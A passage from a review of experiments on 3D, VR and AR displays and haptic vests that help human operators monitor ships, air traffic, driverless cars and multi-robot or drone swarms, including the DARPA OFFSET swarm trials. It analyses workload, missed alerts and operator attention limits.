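| Photographs taken | 15.9% | 82.8% | 29.4% |

People noticed possible collisions and kept track of nearby ships significantly better with either 3D version than with the 2D screen. This agrees with the satellite results, though the gains were much larger. However, the 3D versions also highlighted sea marks and added a coloured compass, so the third dimension may not explain all of the improvement. Lager and Topp also give no false-alarm rates, and people using the 3D displays may have reported more dangers partly because they were more willing to raise an alarm.

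VR had the highest average for collision dangers, 12 points above the 3D screen, but Lager and Topp do not claim that this difference is significant. With so few participants, the difference could be chance or a real benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. Six participants were computer gamers, and they outscored the others on collisions by 38% in VR and by 7% on the 3D screen. Practice might help more in VR, but each figure depends on only three gamers.

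Neither 3D version made a clear difference to grounding dangers. Lager and Topp think this was because participants often failed to switch to the chart room, the best view for that task. Participants had received only a two-minute introduction to each display. The chart room was also the view most like the 2D screen, so a flat chart may still be better for checking a route against shallow water, even when operators have a 3D scene.

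The photographs are a poor measure of mental load. People with the 3D screen could take one by pointing and clicking, while those with the 2D screen had to enter a direction and a distance. Participants in VR enjoyed photographing ships instead of islands, which lowered their score. Buchner and colleagues cite this experiment as finding a lower mental load with the 3D screen than with the 2D screen or VR, but the scores may instead reflect how easy the pictures were to take and how closely people followed the instructions.

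Participants expected VR to be the best tool after 100 hours of practice, rating it 9.6 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for the 3D screen and 4.3 for the 2D screen. They had used VR only briefly, so these ratings are evidence of their enthusiasm, not of what experienced operators would achieve.

### Air traffic without a 3D screen for comparison

Air traffic control seems a natural use for 3D displays, since controllers have to keep aircraft apart vertically as well as horizontally. Gorbunov and Nechaev ran the air traffic experiment mentioned earlier in 2022. According to Buchner and colleagues, the display helped people identify dangerous situations and reduced errors, but the experiment compared it only with the usual 2D view.

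Buchner and colleagues' description of the display as VR is also doubtful. The IEEE conference volume, *2022 Systems of Signals Generating and Processing* (2022), lists the paper as *Augmented Reality Technologies in Air Transport Control Systems*, and Gorbunov (2025), in *Extended reality technologies in higher education*, clearly distinguishes AR from VR. The experiment should therefore not count as evidence for VR without a closer description of the display.

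Gorbunov's 2025 article describes an AR app that air traffic control students in Moscow used on phones and tablets. The app drew virtual aircraft over the camera's picture of the classroom. Students competed to spot pairs that were about to come within 10 kilometres horizontally and 300 metres vertically of each other, and lost points for misses and false alarms. Gorbunov thinks the main advantage was that students could view the traffic from any point and at any scale by moving the device. A 3D scene on a monitor can offer much the same freedom with a mouse, so the missing comparison matters.

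Settgast (2020) reports a more direct test of 3D graphics for air traffic. Controllers had higher situation awareness and lower workload with a 3D view than with a 2D one, though their opinions of the 3D view did not match these results. *How 3D visualisation could unlock airspace challenges* appears to describe the same study, which involved 11 approach controllers from three airports. Buchner and colleagues report that awareness improved regardless of experience, but that the most experienced controllers rated the 3D view lower. They suggest checking whether experienced satellite operators would react the same way.

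## A driverless-car control room rebuilt in virtual reality

A headset can show flat screens arranged around the wearer like the monitors in a control room. This could save a company the cost and space of a wall of monitors, if operators notice as much in the headset as on real monitors. Kalamkar, Biener and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this in three experiments with a control station for driverless cars. In the first, people missed more alerts in VR and found the work more demanding. A newer headset later came close to a physical screen, but only in sessions of about 15 minutes.

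### Four vehicles on a wall of monitors

The researchers modelled their station on one that Valeo, a maker of car parts, uses to supervise four vehicles at once. The operator sits in a driving seat with a steering wheel and pedals, facing five screens:

- A 65-inch screen at the top shows each vehicle's position on a map.
- A screen on the left lists the battery level, network connection and other data for all four vehicles.
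- A screen in the middle gives the speed and driving mode of one selected vehicle.
- A screen on the right shows live video from all four.
- A curved 49-inch screen on the table shows the view from a vehicle that the operator is driving remotely.

The team built this station and then copied it in VR, with every virtual screen the same size and in the same place. Participants saw the copy through an HTC Vive Pro 2 headset. For safety, they supervised simulated vehicles.

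They had to respond to three kinds of visual alert by saying a keyword, and ignore a harmless version of each:

| Keyword | Respond when | Ignore when |
|---|---|---|
| "Map" | Heavy traffic appears on the vehicle's route | Heavy traffic appears elsewhere |
| "Battery" | The battery symbol changes to one bar | It changes to two bars |
| "Camera" | The video freezes | The video becomes jerky |

Each alert lasted five seconds, and people had seven seconds to answer. A 15-minute session contained 18 relevant alerts and 18 harmless ones, so one occurred about every 25 seconds. Kalamkar and colleagues acknowledge that software could detect many of these events by itself, but they used them as stand-ins for events that software can't detect.

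In half the sessions, participants also drove a simulated car along a marked course, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. They decided how to divide their attention. Sixteen people took part in the first experiment, and each tried both displays with and without driving.

### More missed alerts in VR, and twice as many while driving

The paper reports most of its results as percentages, but some are differences in percentage points and others are relative changes. The table gives both.

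| Comparison | From | To | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alerts, wall to VR | 34.5% | 42.2% | 7.7 points | +22% |
| Missed alerts, monitoring only to monitoring while driving | 25.0% | 51.7% | 26.7 points | +107% |
| Workload (0 to 100), wall to VR | 48.5 | 56.5 | 8.0 points | +16.5% |
| Workload, monitoring only to monitoring while driving | 46.8 | 58.2 | 11.4 points | +24% |
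| Distance from the marked course, wall to VR | 0.74 m | 0.91 m | 0.17 m | +22.5% |

The headline figure of 7.6% more missed alerts in VR is therefore a difference in percentage points (the rounded averages give 7.7), averaged over the sessions with and without driving. The paper's other figures imply that people who were only monitoring missed about 21% of alerts at the wall and 29% in VR. That is about 1.5 more missed alerts out of 18, a relative increase of 40%. While driving, they missed about 48% at the wall and 55% in VR.

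Reaction times were almost the same when people only monitored, at 3.26 seconds with the wall and 3.28 in VR. Kalamkar and colleagues used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference falls within a margin chosen beforehand. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a significant difference. But the averages leave out alerts that people noticed too late or not at all, because a missed alert has no reaction time. The miss rate is therefore a better guide to how much VR would weaken oversight.

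Greater caution could explain part of the increase in misses in VR. Participants responded wrongly to 1.7% of all alerts in VR and 2.6% at the wall, a difference that was not significant. If all of these errors were responses to harmless alerts, d′ is about 2.0 for both displays, which would mean that participants could tell the alerts apart equally well but responded less readily in VR. However, this estimate is based on less than one error per session, and some of the errors may have been wrong keywords. Caution also would not explain a miss by someone who was looking at another screen for five seconds and did not see the alert.

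The interviews suggest more physical causes. Eight of the 16 participants said the headset's low resolution strained their eyes. Seven said its narrow view and blurred edges made them move their heads more, and six found its weight tiring. Blur may not have caused many of the misses, though, since Kalamkar and colleagues found no large difference between alerts at the edges and those in the centre. Six participants thought they concentrated better in VR because they couldn't see the room.

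The driving task had a much bigger effect than the choice of display, more than doubling the share of missed alerts. One participant reported looking for alerts only at red lights. The paper's introduction also mentions reaction times a quarter longer, but the results section lists 3.46 seconds with driving and 3.27 without, which is not a significant difference. Kalamkar and colleagues strongly advise against giving one operator both jobs, though the industrial station allows it. They didn't test driving without monitoring, so we don't know how much watching the other vehicles worsened participants' driving.

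### A layout made for monitoring

In the second experiment, 24 people only monitored. The researchers rearranged the information to fit on one 56-inch screen at eye level, with smaller maps and larger camera pictures. Participants used the old wall, the new layout on a physical screen, and the new layout in the same VR headset. The researchers excluded one person because of a misunderstanding and three with extreme results, which left 20 for the analysis.

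People reacted 10.4% faster with the new physical screen than with the old wall. The 11.6% in the introduction is the same difference as a percentage of the reaction time with the new screen. If reaction times were similar to those in the first experiment, people reacted about a third of a second sooner with the new screen, which could matter when the problem is a pedestrian but hardly matters when it is a low battery.

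Reactions with the new layout in VR were no faster than with the old layout on the physical wall. The new layout probably did little to speed up reactions in VR, because reaction times with the wall and its VR copy had been almost equal in the first experiment. This evidence is indirect, since nobody in this experiment used the old layout in the headset.

The displays did not differ significantly in missed alerts (p = 0.65), but the experiment could not show that they were equivalent. Perhaps VR had caused more misses in the first experiment because people had to search a wide wall through a narrow view, and the compact layout removed that problem, but this is a guess. Most people still preferred a physical display. Fourteen of the 24 chose the new screen, six the old wall and four VR, though 14 said they would prefer VR if the headset were lighter and sharper towards the edges.

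### A lighter headset with sharper edges

The third experiment tested that condition with twenty-four people, who used the new layout on the physical screen, in the Vive Pro 2 and in the lighter Meta Quest Pro. The Vive Pro 2 has Fresnel lenses, which are cut into thin rings and tend to blur towards the edges, while the Quest Pro has pancake lenses, which fold the path of the light to save space. *WL-Headset Law* (Wang and Liang, 2026) cites Meta's claim that the Quest Pro is 25% sharper in the centre and 50% sharper at the edges than the Quest 2, which also has Fresnel lenses. This is the maker's own comparison and doesn't include the Vive Pro 2, but it suggests that the edges improved most.

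Average reaction times were 2.75 seconds with the Quest Pro and 2.72 with the physical screen, and the equivalence test confirmed that they were close. Twelve people preferred the Quest Pro, ten the physical screen and two the Vive Pro 2. Those who chose the Quest Pro felt they concentrated better when they couldn't see the room.

In this experiment, reaction times did not differ significantly among the three displays (p = 0.18). Since even the older headset wasn't clearly slower, this doesn't show that better hardware removed the delay found in the second experiment. Sixteen of the participants had also taken part in the second experiment, and eight of those in the first as well. Practice may have helped them, although the researchers found no sign that it favoured one display.

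The Quest Pro still had drawbacks. Workload was 12% lower with the physical screen than with the Quest Pro, and sickness scores were 43% lower. Compared with the Vive Pro 2, the screen reduced workload by 32.5% and sickness scores by 64.5%. By those figures, sickness scores were about 38% lower with the Quest Pro than with the Vive, but the paper gives 64.5% for that comparison too. Six people found the Quest Pro slightly uncomfortable because it pressed on their heads and made them sweat, and three couldn't imagine wearing a headset for long.

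### The limits of copying flat screens

The VR station showed the same information as the wall, in the same flat pictures. The first experiment is therefore a good measure of what people lose by looking at monitors through a headset, but not of what VR could add. Operators in the satellite experiment benefited from 3D graphics, and the control room had none. Even its driving view came from a single simulated camera without depth.

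Kalamkar and colleagues suggest displays that make more use of the headset, such as 3D city maps, stereo or 360-degree video, and screens that grow when they move to the edge of the view. A virtual control room could also switch quickly from a monitoring layout to a driving layout, which is impractical with heavy monitors. Some of this would work without a headset. A monitor can show a 3D city map, and the satellite results suggest people might understand it just as well there. The case for VR is stronger for remote driving, where depth matters constantly, or for an operator who has no room for a wall of screens.

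The participants had driving licences but no training as remote operators, and they faced one alert at a time on roads without other traffic. Half of the events needed an answer. Real operators may wait hours for a serious fault, so these miss rates are not estimates for a normal shift.

### Forty hours in a headset

Fifteen-minute sessions can't show how people would cope with a whole shift. Some of the same researchers had studied longer headset use a year earlier, in *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen university employees and researchers did their own work for five eight-hour days in a Quest 2, and for another five days at a physical screen of similar apparent size and resolution. Half began with the VR week.

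| Average over the week | Physical screen | VR |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 34.4 | 46.5 |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 73.9 | 54.7 |
| Simulator sickness score | 9.2 | 34.3 |
| Length of each break | 7.4 minutes | 10.3 minutes |

All of these differences were significant. Participants also reported 48% more eye strain in VR and felt less productive. One described 45 minutes of high performance followed by three hours of headache. Nine liked being cut off from distractions, but three found it a little frightening not to see who was around them.

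The averages leave out two more people who gave up on their first day in VR. The weight of the headset gave one a migraine after four hours. The other felt anxious, sick and disoriented after about two hours. They were 11% of the 18 participants, though with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 35%. A control room that relied on headsets would need ordinary monitors for staff who react this way, and cover for everyone's longer breaks.

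Visual fatigue fell faster over the week in VR than at the physical screen (p = 0.04), and five participants said they got used to the headset. But the sickness score stayed significantly higher in VR every day. The researchers had deliberately copied a desktop instead of designing the best possible VR office, so participants got most of the drawbacks of a headset and few of its advantages, as in the control room.

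### Soldiers and the IVAS goggles

The US Army tested an AR headset under much harder conditions. Its Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft based on the HoloLens, combined night vision with maps and a view through the soldier's weapon sight. In June 2022, an infantry company at Fort Bragg carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its existing equipment. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, observed the trial.

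The company accomplished its missions more successfully with the existing equipment than with IVAS, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. Soldiers moving in pairs on a firing range hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as eye strain, headache, nausea or neck strain. More than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms in less than three hours (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

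The IVAS results are about wearing an AR headset in the field, not overseeing robots. Soldiers also blamed the headset's poor night vision, unreliability and limited side view, so we can't attribute the worse results to AR graphics. DOT&E later said it could not determine how effective IVAS 1.0 was, because the headset did not represent the planned production model. The redesigned IVAS 1.2 was meant to fix many of these problems. In August 2024, two squads tried it in an assessment that also checked whether its network could support some autonomous robots. DOT&E notes that this assessment and the year's other trials were not operational tests.

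According to DOT&E, the Army cancelled the redesign's operational assessment, planned for April 2025, and ended all testing and production of IVAS. It also started a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. GAO, the US government's auditor, says the nearly 10,000 headsets already made do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, though the Army may use some for testing. Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) quotes the auditor's summary of an Army evaluation, in which soldiers found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than their existing equipment.

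### Measurements on newer headsets

The Quest 2 and IVAS 1.0 are now old designs. Biener, Winston and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had used an Apple Vision Pro regularly for at least six months for *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild*, the best recent account of long wear. Four wore it for at least five hours every day, and another wore it for eight hours on three days a week. Six had got used to the weight and discomfort, but one still got a headache after an hour. Eight said it made them more productive.

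So some people can wear a modern headset for most of a working day. But the interviewees were enthusiasts who had chosen the device, and they would not have included anyone who gave it up because of headaches. They could also take it off whenever they liked, which an operator responsible for four moving vehicles can't always do.

Measurements from less committed users cover much shorter periods. In *Comparing Pass-Through Quality of Mixed Reality Devices* (2025), people read and solved puzzles while seeing the room through each headset's cameras. Average sickness scores were 9.7 with the Vision Pro, 12.7 with the Quest 3 and 19.4 with the Varjo XR-3. The review *Apple Vision Pro* (2026) cites a radiology trial in which three of 25 people had eye strain after sessions averaging 14 minutes. Posture may also matter, since users in *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube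 videos, noticed the weight more when they leaned forward to work than when they leaned back to watch something. None of these studies repeats the week-long comparison with a newer headset, which is the measurement most needed for shift work.

Headsets are getting lighter, but slowly. Wang and Liang compared 241 headset designs from 2016 to 2026 and found that the weight on the head fell by 6.5% a year, after allowing for headset type. At that rate it halves in about ten years. They counted only the weight on the head, so some of the reduction comes from moving the battery or computer elsewhere. For headsets as light as ordinary glasses (30 grams), they project that average sharpness in the centre of the view will match normal eyesight around 2035, if the trends continue.

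### A vibrating vest beside the monitors

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest that warns an operator of a hazard by vibrating on the part of the body that corresponds to the hazard's direction. Eighteen people without headsets monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone using three 48-inch screens alone, the vest alone with the screens switched off, or both.

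In each trial, up to three other vehicles started about 50 metres away and converged at 15 metres per second. They could come from eight positions around the car, or from 14 positions at three heights around the drone. Participants then said how many vehicles there were, where they came from and in what order. They also rated their awareness with SART and their workload with NASA-TLX.

| Average rating | Monitors | Vest | Both |
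|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

People rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the monitors alone, and the vest made no significant difference to workload. They rated the drone lower on awareness and higher on workload than the car. (The text gives 23.7 for the car with both displays, but the ratings behind the score add up to about 25.4, so the paper's table, with 25.5, is probably right.)

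The awareness scores are less informative than they look. SART adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation seemed:

awareness = understanding + supply of attention − demand.

The awareness score was 5.3 points lower for the drone than for the car with the monitors alone. Higher demand lowered it by 5.6 points and poorer understanding by 2.1, while a greater supply of attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from people finding the drone task harder, which the workload scale had already measured. The drone could also face hazards from more positions, so the experiment doesn't establish that aircraft are inherently harder to monitor than cars.

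The vest result has a similar problem. People rated their awareness higher when they could see nothing than when they could see the hazards on three monitors. They may have located the hazards better because the vest gave them the directions, or they may only have felt more confident. Their spoken reports could have shown which, but the analysis covers only the ratings.

The vest also warned people of hazards that were not marked on the monitors, and its warnings were always correct. A fair comparison would mark the same hazards with arrows on the screen and include some false warnings. If the vest still helped in such a test, it could be a cheaper addition to a control room than a headset, and it would leave the operator's view clear.

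### From a simulated trial to a real control room

Most of these experiments used simulated agents, so it matters whether people behave the same way with real ones. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. In the study, 28 people guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of patrol robots. Half worked in the real buildings, and the other half moved through a computer model of them on an ordinary screen, at their own measured walking speed. The robots sent an alert when they detected an intruder, and participants also had to keep the servers from overheating.

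The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, trust in the robots or awareness, which the researchers measured with SAGAT questions. In the real buildings, people mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the video feeds, while more of those in the virtual buildings patrolled. By the last trial, overall workload was higher in the real task (70 out of 100, against 58 in the virtual one), with more physical but less mental demand.

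People with higher awareness scores did better at stopping intruders and controlling the temperature in the virtual buildings, but the researchers found no significant relationship between awareness and performance in the real ones. They suggest that people who patrolled had to predict where trouble would start, while those who stayed in the monitoring room were limited mainly by how fast they could walk to it. A display that raised awareness might improve results in the simulation but make little difference in a real building. With 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a relationship in the real buildings or a modest difference in average performance.

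Simulation probably distorts a control room less than it distorts a patrol. A remote operator sits in a chair and looks at screens whether the vehicles are real or not, while a simulated patrol replaces walking with a keyboard. The control-room experiments differed from real work mainly in consequences and pace, since participants knew that a missed alert would hurt no one and events came every 25 seconds. The comparison between the wall and the headset is therefore more likely than the miss rates to carry over to real control rooms.

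A company could check this without putting anyone at risk. Trained operators could watch live vehicles in a headset for a full shift while a colleague at the physical wall remained in charge, and researchers could count the real events each person noticed.

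## One operator supervising several robots, and more than a hundred

The operators in the driverless-car control room missed about a fifth of the alerts, even though they were watching only four vehicles on real monitors and had no driving to do. Nobody can continuously watch each of ten robots, let alone a hundred. The operator has to divide attention among them, handle simultaneous faults, and rely on software to summarize many machines as a few groups. A headset can spread this information over more space than a monitor can, but it doesn't increase the amount of attention the operator has.

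### When robots fill the operator's time

If each robot needs 20 seconds of attention every five minutes, 15 robots take up all of one operator's time (15 × 20 = 300 seconds). If the operator also needs five seconds to recall what each robot was doing, each visit lasts 25 seconds and the limit falls to 12 robots. Researchers call this limit the fan-out. It depends on neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot can work well without attention. Ignoring recall time, one person could handle 45 robots if each needed 20 seconds only every 15 minutes.

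Fifteen is also optimistic because robots don't take turns. If they need help at random moments, some have to wait while the operator deals with others. The average wait is

wait = ρS / (2(1 − ρ)),

where S is the length of a visit and ρ is the share of time that the operator is busy. With ten robots and visits of 20 seconds, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time and a robot waits 20 seconds on average. With 12 robots the wait is 40 seconds, and with 14 it is 140 seconds. (Robots that stop and wait make no new requests, so real queues would be somewhat shorter.) An operator who seems to have a little time to spare may therefore already be too slow to prevent an accident.

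The calculation also assumes that robots can detect when they need help. A robot with a fault it can't detect will never join the queue, so the operator has to find it by looking around. At two seconds per robot, checking a hundred robots takes 200 seconds, and a fault would go unseen for about 100 seconds on average.

Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023), in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*, describe how the demands on an operator's attention grow with the size of the team. If the robots work independently, the demand rises in proportion to their number. If the operator must also keep them from interfering with each other, it rises roughly with the square of the number, because ten robots form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. In a swarm, the robots coordinate among themselves and the operator directs them as a single group, so adding robots ideally creates little extra work.

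Swarms can perform better when the operator leaves them alone for a while, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. A swarm needs time to settle after a command, and a new command that comes too early makes it start settling again. This makes oversight harder, because a disorderly swarm may be about to settle or may be failing, and the operator has to know which before intervening.

### Two drones on a screen and in a headset

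Most experiments that compare displays for robot teams use very few robots. Roldán, Peña-Tapia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness*, had 24 people monitor recorded missions in which two drones put out fires and followed an intruder in a room about five metres by seven. The drones had flown the missions a year earlier, and the researchers replayed them on a conventional screen and in an HTC Vive headset.

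The screen showed an overhead map of the room and a panel with the selected drone's battery level, height, speed and task. The VR version was a full-size copy of the room that people could walk or teleport around. Each drone had a translucent label that showed its battery level and task and always turned to face the wearer.

Half of the displays also used neural networks, which the researchers called predictive components, to estimate how important each drone was at that moment and how much danger it was in. On the screen, the software automatically selected the more important drone and showed a warning sign when a drone was in danger. In VR, a spotlight followed the more important drone, and a cloud of smoke surrounded a drone in danger.

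Each person used one screen version and one VR version. The researchers paused each mission twice for ten SAGAT questions, and people rated their workload at the end.

| Average score | Screen | VR |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, no prediction | 14.91 | 16.25 |
| Awareness, with prediction | 14.33 | 16.46 |
| Workload, no prediction | 853 | 638 |
| Workload, with prediction | 915 | 740 |

Averaged over the versions with and without prediction, VR raised awareness by about 1.7 points on a 20-question test (p = 0.042) and lowered workload by 22% (p = 0.02). Prediction lowered awareness by 0.6 points on the screen, raised it by 0.2 points in VR, and was associated with higher workload on both displays, but none of these effects was significant.

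The gain may not have come from immersion, because the VR version also had 3D graphics, the sound of the drones' rotors and vibrating controllers. It showed the labels of both drones at once, while people using the screen without prediction had to click to switch between them, and two complained about this. A second panel would have fixed this cheaply. The 3D graphics alone may account for much of the gain, as in the satellite experiment, but Roldán and colleagues did not test a 3D scene on a monitor.

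The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The researchers put the experiment's statistical power at 30%, so it would usually miss an effect of the size they were looking for. When such a weak test does find a significant effect, it tends to overestimate the effect's size.

The prediction aids were a rough first attempt, so their failure is weak evidence against better ones. The networks learned from one operator's opinions of eight recorded missions. They followed the rise and fall of danger but often underestimated its peaks, when warnings matter most. The reported error rates for the danger warnings were low (5.1% for one drone and 1.6% for the other), but danger was rare, so software that never gave a warning might also have had a low error rate. Roldán and colleagues think people needed training to interpret the cues.

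Roldán and several of the same colleagues followed this up in *Bringing Adaptive and Immersive Interfaces to Real-World Multi-Robot Scenarios* (2019). In exercises that imitated an accident at an infrastructure site, they compared a conventional interface with one that combined VR and hints about the state of the mission. The results favoured the combined interface on workload, awareness and performance. But people got the headset and the hints together, so the follow-up, unlike the first experiment, can't separate the effects of VR and prediction.

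### A miniature map in the room

An AR headset can also show robots that are somewhere else by placing a small virtual model of their surroundings in the operator's room. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025), in *HORUS*, built such a model for the Meta Quest 3 and call it mixed reality. The model stays in one place in the room, like a physical model on a table, but its graphics don't line up with a real robot as an arrow overlaid on the robot's path would.

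The operator selects a robot on the map to open a panel with its battery level, speed and current task. The map can show the robot's camera image and its laser measurements, which turn red within half a metre of an obstacle. The operator can send a robot to a point, draw a route for it or drive it by hand.

Twenty people each used two real robots to search offices along a corridor for five printed markers. Ten used HORUS, and the other ten drove the robots by joystick while watching a large camera view and could switch between robots.

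| Average result | HORUS | Driving only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 8 min 42 s | 11 min 17 s |
| Usability, 0 to 100 | 82.3 | 68.5 |
| Overall workload, 1 to 5 | 2.43 | 2.48 |
| Mental demand, 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Frustration, 1 to 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Training time | 18 min | 7 min |

The driving-only group also wore the Quest 3, so the experiment can't show that a headset is better than a monitor. That group also had no map and couldn't send a robot to a destination without driving it. HORUS users finished 23% sooner, probably mainly because one robot could travel on its own while they attended to the other. A map on a tablet would allow that too.

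Adekoya and colleagues noticed that HORUS users tended to send their robots to different areas, while the others often worked with one robot at a time. We would expect this if autonomous travel increased the robots' neglect tolerance, but the researchers give no counts or measurements of the behavior. Overall workload scores were nearly equal, but HORUS users may have had more mental demand and less frustration. The paper reports the difference in frustration as significant (p = 0.04), but the same kind of test gives p = 0.09 when calculated from the paper's averages and standard deviations.

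A later version lets several people supervise the same robots. In *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026), 18 pairs wearing Quest 3 headsets searched a simulated office and a simulated hospital with three robots. In one condition, both people stood in the same room and saw the same map in the same place. In the other, they were in separate rooms with their own copies of the map.

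Pairs found an average of 3.94 of the ten markers when they shared a map and 4.22 when they worked in separate rooms, not a significant difference (p = 0.63). Workload was also about the same. But people rated their collaboration higher with the shared map (5.29, compared with 4.09) and said they knew more about what their partner was doing. This may be due to talking rather than the map, because pairs who shared a map were in the same room and could talk, while those in separate rooms could not. A voice link between the separate rooms would have made the comparison fairer.

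Experience with driving robots remotely may have mattered more than the arrangement of the maps. Pairs in which at least one person had such experience found an average of 8.87 markers over the two searches, and pairs without any found 4.67 (p = 0.049). But the averages imply that only three of the 18 pairs had no experience, so this comparison depends on very few people.

To prevent conflicting commands, the software lets only one person control a robot at a time. The robot looks green to that person, red to everyone else and white when it is free. If the person stops using it, someone else can take over. This arrangement worked throughout the study, but two people could each assume that the other is watching a white robot. An emergency stop would also have to be exempt from the rule, so that anyone who sees a red robot heading for a person can stop it.

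### Hiding information to make room

With more robots, the labels become a problem. In *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021) tested whether operators do better when software hides some of the labels. They had nuclear fusion plants in mind, where robots will have to do maintenance in places people can't enter.

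Twenty-six people, half of them robotics professionals, used an HTC Vive headset to supervise nine simulated robots. Some robots explored, some recharged others and some inspected equipment. The display had four layers of information: text about each robot, icons for its type and battery, lines for planned paths, and red areas for contamination. Wearers could make themselves larger or smaller with a pinching gesture, to look down on the whole site or stand beside a single robot.

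Everyone tried five versions in random order:

- The first version showed everything.
- The second had a slider for choosing which layers to show.
- The third chose the layers according to the wearer's size. A small wearer saw details of individual robots, and a giant saw information about the whole site.
- The fourth hid distant information, with a shorter range for smaller wearers.
- The fifth chose layers by size and also hid distant information.

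Hiding information did not significantly improve performance. People liked the unfiltered version best, with an average rank of 2.2 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the slider and 3.4 for the version with both kinds of filtering. They also found information harder to locate in the version with both kinds than in the unfiltered one, because they had to shrink themselves and then move close to a robot to read its text. One participant said that hiding distant information made it impossible to survey the robots quickly.

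Butters and colleagues think the task was too easy for filtering to help. Sixteen of the 26 participants finished everything within the four-minute limit, and ten of the 11 comments on the subject favoured seeing as much as possible at once. So nine robots with four layers of information did not overwhelm people, but the experiment doesn't show how they would manage with 50. It also doesn't compare VR with a monitor, because every version was in VR.

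Filtering by distance seems a particularly poor fit for oversight. Someone walking among robots can reasonably assume that nearby things matter most, but someone responsible for all of them can't, because the faulty robot may be one they aren't looking at. Filtering by type has a similar weakness, since an operator who has chosen to see only planned paths won't notice an empty battery. As with the satellite labels, it would be safer to hide only normal values.

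### Directing a swarm by tactics

The largest real test of a headset for supervising robots took place in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OFFSET aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for missions in cities. One of its two main teams, called CCAST and led by Raytheon BBN, used a VR interface called I3 as its main control system. At one point a single operator directed 130 real vehicles and 30 simulated ones, according to Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*.

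The robots were small, cheap rovers and quadcopters, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. They searched mock towns at army training sites, where printed tags stood for civilians, enemies, bombs and pieces of intelligence. Some tags could disable a robot by radio until it reached a "medic".

The operator, called the swarm commander, sat indoors near the site without a direct view of it and wore a Valve Index headset. I3 showed the town as a virtual sand table that the commander could turn, enlarge and move by hand. The team built the model from recent aerial images. The commander could also look through walls to see robots inside buildings.

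The commander gives orders as tactics. To inspect a building, for example, the commander touches it on the sand table and chooses "Surveil". Software called the dispatcher then picks suitable robots nearby, such as drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The robots plan their own routes, and a fresh drone can take over when another's battery runs low. The commander can also start larger parts of a plan that the team prepared before the mission. According to Oregon State University, researcher Julie Adams compares this to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments.

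Tactics greatly reduce the attention robots need. With the figures from the earlier example, a hundred separate robots would need 2,000 seconds of attention every five minutes, or nearly seven operators. If the same robots worked in ten groups and each group needed 20 seconds, one operator would be busy for 200 of the 300 seconds. The remaining 100 seconds for individual problems would not be enough to help two robots for a minute each.

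In the field, Walker, Hamell and colleagues found on several occasions that a single failure could seriously affect a mission, mostly by adding to the operator's stress and demanding attention, although researchers often say that swarms are robust because the group can carry on when one member fails. Faults can also have a common cause. The robots needed a clear line to the radio base station, so several could lose contact together when they went behind a building.

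I3 draws a group as a coloured cloud that is denser where there are more robots. This makes it easy to see where the group is, but hard to notice that one of 20 robots has stopped. The commander therefore depends on other signals, such as a marker that turns yellow when a robot loses contact, or a spoken message that a tactic has failed. A commander who already suspects that something is wrong with a robot can touch it to see its battery level, current tactic and planned route.

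I3 also hides some objects, but mostly according to their importance. Enemies and other hazards are visible at any distance, while civilians appear only when the commander's viewpoint is very close. This avoids the main weakness of the distance filter in the fusion experiment, which could hide distant hazards. But hiding civilians is a questionable choice for oversight. A commander who has to judge whether the robots are behaving acceptably needs to know where the civilians are, and would have to go looking for them.

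Moving around the model adds to the time and effort of switching between distant groups. The team saved views of important places so that the commander could jump between them, but a sudden jump was disorienting, and the commander needed time to reorient. A smooth automatic movement could make the commander uneasy. The saved views were therefore of limited use, and the commander mostly moved the model by hand.

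### Overloaded 3.2% of the time

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence is the workload of the team's two trained commanders, which they measured during the final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

An algorithm continually estimated the commanders' workload. It estimated cognitive, speech, auditory and physical workload from recorded measurements, including physiological ones, and visual workload from a model. It then combined these into an overall estimate, which it classified as overload if it crossed a threshold. Of 12,181 overall estimates, 3.2% were classified as overload. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says that the commanders crossed the threshold often, but only for a few minutes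 at a time, and still completed their missions.

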